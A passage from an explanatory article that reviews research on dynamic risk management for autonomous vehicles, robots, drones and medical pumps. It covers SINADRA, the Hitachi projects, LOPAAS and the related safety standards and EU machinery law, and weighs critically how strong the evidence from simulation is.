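Time to collision is infinite in all three rows because the cars are travelling at the same speed. A worst-case rule would require a gap of more than 7 metres in all three. If someone had decided that a 1.1% chance of a dent was acceptable, the following car could use SINADRA's estimate to drop back by a little over a metre when the camera reports a pedestrian and keep the shorter gap otherwise.

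The estimate depends heavily on numbers that are hard to know. The software runs equally well whether the camera's false reports are assumed to occur in 5% or 20% of cases, but at 5% the same report of a pedestrian means a 12.3% probability of collision, nearly double the probability at 20%.

Reich and colleagues demonstrated the component in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front would brake. The demonstration is evidence that the four steps can work together in simulation. But CARLA's drivers are programmed, so even a perfect forecast of their behaviour would not show that the probabilities hold for people. Schneider and colleagues mention a later method that builds the prediction models with machine learning. Recordings of real traffic could then supply the probabilities, although developers would again have to assure a learned model.

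### Rules and learned ratings as alternatives

Haupt's safety rules do not use probabilities. Haupt tested them in a set of simulated scenarios on a function that drives a car on the motorway, and the car could infer the risk from the rules. An assessor can read such rules one by one, which is hard to do with a trained network, but each rule has to set a cutoff, so it cannot easily express how likely something is. In the braking example, the car in front is about six times as likely to brake when the camera reports a pedestrian as when it reports none, but it is still far from certain to brake.

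By contrast, Patel (2024), in *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, trained models to predict severity and controllability from simulated motorway driving. Liggesmeyer also reviewed this thesis. Patel's tests included a car that accelerated by itself at 12 and 27 m/s, a car in front that braked in an emergency, and vehicles that cut into or out of the lane at 22 m/s. Patel reports accurate predictions across these scenarios and found that the models should combine features based on time, distance and impact. This supports the suspicion that the 2018 network had too narrow a target. The related paper *LADRI* (2024) similarly criticises risk models based on convolutional networks for concentrating on distance and velocity.

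However, the training and test scenes both came from simulation. Patel's accuracy therefore measures how well a model reproduces ratings of simulated events, and a wrong assumption in the simulator could affect training and testing in the same way.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a more recent test that resembles SINADRA more closely. Researchers put a Bayesian network into the control loop of a simulated car in CARLA and changed the weather as it drove. The network used the weather, the type of road and the car's speed to calculate how much confidence the system deserved at each moment. The test adds evidence that a car can evaluate such a network as it drives and that the result can follow changing conditions. But the inputs describe the car's operating conditions, not what other road users intend, so confidence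 in the sensors could be high on a clear day even when a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

### Pain relief for simulated patients

The group also tried the approach on patient-controlled analgesia, in which a patient presses a button to receive an extra dose of painkiller from an infusion pump. Too much of a strong painkiller can suppress breathing, but if the pump withholds a dose unnecessarily, the patient is left in pain.

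Hospitals can connect a drug pump to monitors that warn staff or block a dose. Such systems usually compare a few measurements with fixed thresholds. The thresholds take little account of the patient's history or other treatment, and staff receive a great many alarms. *Dynamic Risk Assessment Enabling Automated Interventions for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Leite, Schneider and Adler, 2019) replaces the thresholds with a Bayesian network and evaluates it in a simulated clinical environment.

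Their network includes both the patient's condition and the equipment's current ability to detect and respond to a problem. If a nurse removes a heart-rate sensor or replaces it with a less reliable one, the risk estimate can change even though the patient's condition has not. This partly answers the objection by Gyllenhammar and colleagues that such models consider only the external situation. It also makes DRA and DCA harder to separate, because the sensor's capability becomes a variable in the risk model.

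Leite Júnior developed this into a doctoral thesis, *A Dynamic Risk Assessment Approach For Cooperative Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). The thesis builds a separate network for each combination of devices, such as a pulse oximeter (which measures oxygen in the blood) alone, a respiration monitor alone, or both. The experiments, guided by an international team of medical experts, simulated patients in four settings: lung surgery, cardiac surgery, hip replacement and knee replacement. The evaluation counted false alarms and missed dangers, and measured how long treatment remained available.

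Leite Júnior concluded that the approach was feasible. Measuring availability as well as missed dangers makes the test more useful, since a pump that never gave an extra dose would do well on safety alone. But medical experts also defined the five classes that the networks use to sort their values. The results therefore indicate how well the model matches expert judgement on simulated patients. A clinical trial would be needed to show whether fewer real patients would suffer an overdose.

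### Tests with real machines

RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* describes a planned project to combine IESE's driving models with those of the robotics laboratory at the university in Kaiserslautern (now RPTU), and to evaluate them in simulation and in an autonomous shuttle bus. A pedestrian zone suits such a test because it has the crowds in which Trapp's people mover would get stuck. The description gives no results.

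SINADRA has also been part of a system for drones that search for people after a disaster. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the system with three drones, which combined simulation with flights. When the person-detection software is uncertain, SINADRA estimates how serious it would be to have missed somebody. If the risk is high, the drone scans the area again at once; otherwise, it moves on.

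In one scenario, the uncertainty exceeded 90% at a high altitude. After the drone descended, the uncertainty fell to about 75% and the detection accuracy reached 99.8%. Nikolaou and colleagues do not give the accuracy at the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unclear. SINADRA also ran alongside two other monitors, and the researchers did not measure its contribution separately.

If a detector is right 99.8% of the time, an uncertainty of 75% cannot be the probability that it is wrong. The uncertainty may still help in deciding when to fly lower, but a Bayesian network that treated it as a probability of error would greatly overestimate the risk.

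Another scenario compared the drones with and without the new software. One drone's battery charge dropped suddenly from 80% to 40%. Without the software, the drone returned to base for a new battery. With it, the drone continued until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, by which time it had finished the mission. Availability rose from 80% to about 91%, but this gain in performance came with a risk that would be hard to accept above a crowd. A reliability monitor, not SINADRA, produced the failure estimate.

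### Checking the probabilities

In their SESAME report, the University of Hull and IESE set out what developers must do before anyone can trust a risk monitor. They must justify the choice of features with a systematic HARA, demonstrate that the assumptions behind the predictions are valid, and argue that the metric suits the risk. Simulation can help with much of this. For example, developers can add rain or remove a sensor and check whether the risk estimate changes in the right direction. But they need data about people to validate assumptions about human behaviour.

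This is feasible for common behaviour. If the network in the braking example correctly puts the probability of braking at 22% on 1,000 occasions, the front car should brake on about 220 of them. A count below 195 or above 245 would be good reason to doubt the network's estimate. Developers could record that many approaches at a busy crossing without putting anyone in additional danger.

Collisions are too rare for the same method. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one manoeuvre in a million ends in a collision, developers would need about three million consecutive collision-free manoeuvres. A simulator can run that many, but its collision rate depends on how its programmers made the other drivers behave and on which hazards, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, they thought to include.

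## Use in industrial projects and standards

To sell a machine that can adjust its own safety limits, a firm needs partner machines that exchange safety information in a common format. It also needs an assessor who will accept the result. To provide a common format, the EU project DEIS developed the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), a data package that describes how dependable a system or component is and can include a machine-readable assurance case for it.

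Adler and Feth wrote in ERCIM News in 2019 that machines from different makers could avoid many worst-case assumptions by sharing information about a situation. Any machine might be wrong, so each should also send the reasons for its information. In an assurance case, a claim is true if several smaller claims are true and certain assumptions hold. The receiving machine can test some of those assumptions on the spot.

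Suppose a sensor at a warehouse junction reports to an approaching robot that the aisle round the corner is empty and, according to the assurance case, such reports are reliable between 0 and 40 °C. If the hall is at −5 °C, the robot ignores the report and treats the aisle as occupied. A ConSert could express the same condition, but it contains only the outcome of the safety argument, whereas a DDI can contain the argument itself.

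Adler and Feth also suggested that a machine might reject information if too many of the assumptions behind it were arguable. This is hard to automate. A robot can count the assumptions marked as arguable, but the engineer who wrote the argument has little reason to mark them.

### Hitachi's warehouse robots

Hitachi and IESE have worked together since 2021. In April of that year Hitachi presented its own method, "symbiotic safety", for places where people and machines work side by side. Hitachi set safety rules for each work area and had the system check whether people and machines were behaving safely. The usual approach in such places is to slow the machines down, which reduces efficiency.

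The joint project applied ConSerts and SINADRA to mobile robots in a warehouse. In *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022), Reich, Gerber and colleagues from IESE and Hitachi describe the two safety concepts they wanted to replace. One keeps robots and people in separate spaces. The other draws a risk area around each worker, based on a worst-case assumption about where the worker might go, and stops the robot if its planned path overlaps that area.

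The second concept wastes the most time when a robot follows somebody. The paper cites ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards on machinery, which uses an assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Suppose a robot is driving down an aisle at 1.2 m/s behind a worker walking at the same speed. The robot responds after half a second and brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 1.7 seconds and 1.3 metres to stop. If the worker immediately turned round and walked towards it, they would cover another 2.7 metres in that time, so the robot must stay 4 metres behind. If it could rely on the worker not to turn back, 1.3 metres would be enough even if the worker stopped instantly.

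The gain is much smaller when the worker and the robot are approaching each other. A worker walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s covers 2 metres before the robot stops, so the robot needs a gap of 3.4 metres, only slightly less than the worst-case rule requires.

SINADRA estimates what the worker will do. According to Fraunhofer, it can base this estimate on the worker's current task or on how people have previously moved at that spot. Somebody fetching goods from the far end of the aisle, for instance, is unlikely to turn back halfway. ConSerts describe what the robot can currently guarantee. In the example, a robot with worn brakes would need more than 1.3 metres, however predictable the worker was.

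The engineers first analysed and modelled how risks and capabilities vary in the warehouse. Monitors on the running system then use these models to determine which variant applies. The team used safeTbox, an IESE software tool that combines the modelling techniques. Schneider and colleagues report that in a smart-logistics application, developers also formally linked SINADRA's runtime models to the safety documents from development. An assessor can use these links to trace a probability in the network back to the hazard that made it relevant.

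Fraunhofer IESE reports a predicted 20% cut in the robots' movement time, but only in scenarios where people and robots move in similar directions. This corresponds to a 25% higher average speed over the same distance. The saving for a whole warehouse would be smaller. If robots spent a quarter of their driving time in such scenarios and gained nothing elsewhere, their total driving time would fall by 5%, and loading time would not change.

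According to a second account from Fraunhofer IESE, the evaluation took place in a simulation. The figure comes from the developers. Both accounts describe the efficiency gain but give no number for near misses or collisions, so readers cannot tell how much of the unused safety margin the robots gave up to save time.

IESE says that Hitachi used one part of the work, the model-based engineering approach, in a development project and intended to transfer it to others. This is an industrial use of the method, but it doesn't mean that robots in a working warehouse were assessing their own risk.

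### From forklifts to a pedestrian crossing

In August 2023, Adler said that dynamic risk management worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. There is no public report that Hitachi did so. Hitachi (2024) announced the next result of the collaboration on 29 March. It involved a self-driving vehicle, and the announcement did not mention forklifts.

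Hitachi had already studied driverless forklifts with another institute, Fraunhofer IKS. The institute's *Infrastructure sensors for safe, automated forklifts* describes a simulation in which a forklift and a worker reached a blind corner at about the same time. Some of the virtual workers let the forklift pass and others ignored it. With sensors installed in the building, the forklifts crossed in 30% less time on average and avoided all collisions. The gain came from information about what was round the corner, so it is little evidence of the value of estimating a worker's intentions. Further simulations of the whole warehouse revealed hazards that the researchers had not expected.

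Fraunhofer IESE describes a shuttle-bus project with Hitachi in which a self-driving vehicle had to deal with people at a pedestrian crossing. The vehicle's fixed worst-case setting assumed that any pedestrian might suddenly move as fast as an Olympic champion sprinter, at about 10 m/s. Under that assumption, a bus that needs three seconds to clear the crossing would have to wait for everyone within 30 metres of the crossing, although somebody walking at 1.5 m/s covers only 4.5 metres in that time.

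The developers combined SINADRA with symbiotic safety to replace this assumption when the situation allowed. ConSerts handled the vehicle's own limits, including functions that worked as designed but were not good enough for the conditions. For instance, if low sun dazzled a camera, the vehicle might no longer be able to judge walking speed and would have to return to the cautious setting. The team used DDI technology to turn the models into software that ran on the vehicle.

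Hitachi tested the vehicle with a driver and an assistant on board. When pedestrians often ran out in front of the vehicle, the safety function stopped it. As more pedestrians followed the rules, the vehicle switched to a different safety function and stopped less often. IESE describes tests in simulation and on a closed site at Hitachi's campus in Japan, and reports that the vehicle no longer had to wait every time it met a pedestrian. Neither Hitachi nor IESE gives the number of runs or how much less often the vehicle stopped.

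This is the fullest test of the group's methods on a real vehicle, because it combined risk assessment, capability assessment and DDIs. But the rate at which pedestrians obey the rules is an average and can't reliably predict what the next pedestrian will do. If one pedestrian in a thousand still runs out and a bus meets 200 a day, it will meet one who runs out about every five days. The vehicle must be able to stop for that person even after it has relaxed its assumptions, and only a much longer trial could show how reliably it does so.

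### LOPAAS and the claim that safe cars are slow

For road traffic, the group's largest recent effort was LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems). It began in October 2021 with the announcement *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering*, and an internal Fraunhofer programme funded it with 3 million euros for three years. IESE contributed dynamic risk management, Fraunhofer IKS worked on recognising situations with AI and monitoring the uncertainty, and the University of York contributed its experience in constructing safety arguments. The partners wanted to produce a reference architecture with a matching safety argument, feed both into standards, and eventually enable autonomous vehicles to drive faster and less hesitantly.

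The project addressed robotaxis and highway pilots, and examined its safety concepts in scenarios with a highway pilot. A highway pilot is software that does all the driving in a private car on well-mapped stretches of motorway in simple weather. These limits remove some of the uncertainty that makes worst-case design restrictive, because a car that operates only in good weather need not keep the distance required on ice. The behaviour of other drivers remains uncertain. Fraunhofer expected dynamic risk management to help the car anticipate more and avoid hard braking. For example, if a car in the next lane is closing on a slow lorry, the highway pilot can slow down before that car pulls out.

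LOPAAS was due to end in June 2024. In July, a trade notice, Driving Vision News' *Lopaas*, reported that the project had developed its architecture. The partners' staff also published related work during these years. *Structuring Research Related to Dynamic Risk Management for Autonomous Systems* (Adler, Reich and Hawkins, 2023) aims to organise the field. Philipp Schleiß of Fraunhofer, who helped run the LOPAAS workshop, co-wrote the *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management*. It classifies schemes by how useful the system remains and how well developers can assure them, and identifies precise, trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major way to increase usefulness. This work is conceptual. Testing the project's central aim would require running the same highway pilot with and without dynamic risk management and comparing speed, comfort and safety.

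The workshop's organisers had doubts about cars as a first application of autonomy. In *EDCC 2024*, Fraunhofer IESE's programme for the April 2024 workshop, they noted that many of the car industry's predictions had not come true and that companies were stepping back. They planned a session on whether other uses of autonomy would be easier to make safe.

LOPAAS was based on the premise that a self-driving car safe enough to release would be too slow to be useful. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities and reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Passengers evidently accept the speed of these safer cars, so the premise is wrong in its strong form. A weaker version could still be true, because crash figures don't measure journey times, and the cars might be able to drive less cautiously without causing more harm.

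Waymo's figures compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with driverless cars that manage risk differently, so they are not a test of dynamic risk management.

Waymo carried passengers on city streets for years before it offered them freeway rides. A better estimate of collision risk would not solve every problem on freeways. For example, it might not keep a car out of a lane closed for roadworks, because an empty closed lane can look safer than a busy open one.

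German industry has also worked on safety after release by combining safety assurance with the continuous updating of car software. Klöss, Bohara and colleagues (2025), in *MANNHEIM*, report on a three-year publicly funded project that took this approach, led by TTTech Auto with IESE taking part. The project demonstrated its methods in four industrial applications. Monitoring a vehicle in use helps engineers improve and re-certify the next version of its software, whereas in dynamic risk management the vehicle itself has to respond, sometimes within a second.

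### Rules for certified protective devices

Factories and warehouses may be simpler environments than roads, but their safety rules are poorly suited to dynamic risk management. Adler and Feth described the problem in their 2019 article. By then Feth had moved from IESE to SICK, a German sensor maker.

Industrial engineers usually safeguard a dangerous machine with a dedicated protective device, such as a safety laser scanner. The scanner triggers a stop if anything enters a preconfigured field, for example the three metres in front of a robot. It evaluates its data in a fixed way and provides only this function, at a guaranteed integrity level. IEC 61496-3, a standard for this type of sensor, specifies what the manufacturer must do to reach that level.

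The EU's Machinery Directive explicitly covers protective devices that detect people, and a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to Adler and Feth, this has encouraged a belief that safety means conforming to such standards. Dynamic risk management needs more than a signal that something has entered a sensor's detection field. To keep a shorter distance behind a worker, a robot must identify the object as a person and determine where the person is and which way they are walking. It may also need information from another firm's machine, which a standard for a single sensor does not cover.

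IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification that was new in 2019, offered a way around the obstacle. It gives guidance on safety functions that the standards for particular sensors do not cover. Developers can use radar or ultrasound, combine several kinds of sensor, use sensors outdoors, and have the system classify objects or determine their position, but they must analyse what the sensor can do in the intended application. Adler and Feth argued that a group of machines sharing information about risk could count as a safety-related sensor system under the specification.

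They also proposed putting the results of this analysis into the sensor's machine-readable assurance case. A customer could then use the sensor in a critical application that its maker had not foreseen. SICK supported the specification and had a commercial interest in it, since new safety functions would create new uses for its sensors. IESE also mentions a "success story" with SICK as an example of DDIs in industrial production.

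The specification makes it possible to argue for a new kind of sensor system, but it does not settle how a machine should judge risk. The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 addresses that question more directly. Schneider and colleagues cite clause 12.4 of part 3 for the use of safety supervisors to monitor a system's nominal behaviour. They add that supervisors evaluate the risks of possible behaviours over different time horizons. For a car, the decisions could include whether to brake in the next second, whether to overtake, and whether to choose a route that avoids a school at closing time.

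Adler said in 2020 that the rule also treats the assurance case as a core concept, as does the standard UL 4600. Manufacturers can therefore cite a published rule when they argue that a product with a supervisor is safe. They still need a criterion for separating safe situations from unsafe ones. Schneider and colleagues say that identifying the relevant risk factors and combining them into such a criterion is an unsolved challenge.

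Adler and Detlev Richter of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, belonged to a working group on AI in manufacturing. The group agreed that dynamic risk management was needed and drafted a recommendation on it for Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI. Richter presented his own vision of dynamic risk management at IESE's workshop in 2020.

TÜV SÜD has since developed the Adaptive Safety & Security System, which evaluates risk at runtime. According to the programme for SICK's *Beyond safety Forum* in December 2025, the system is patented and pilot projects were under way. Robert Puto, who led its development, was to speak there about evaluating safety and cybersecurity risks together. The programme does not connect the system to IESE's methods, so it is best seen as parallel work. Still, the system shows that a company that certifies machines sees a market for assessing their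 risk during operation.

### The law for driverless machines in late 2026

EU Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 manufacturers are still placing machines on the market under the directive. The regulation adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for systems that continue to evolve through machine learning. In the regulation, a "supervisor" is a person who remotely oversees an autonomous mobile machine, so fitting a safety supervisor in IESE's sense does not by itself meet the requirement for human supervision.

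Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French institute for occupational safety research, reported in KANBrief's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025) that some machines reach the market labelled as compliant before their makers have fully developed them. He said that safety scanners cannot cover every situation a moving machine may encounter, and he considered it an open question whether such machines could be guaranteed to comply with the new regulation.

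INRS helps develop EN ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, and Blaise wants designers to remove the technical shortcomings as quickly as possible. Until then, he expects firms using the machines to analyse where goods and people move before buying, keep the working area largely clear, put up signs and train their staff.
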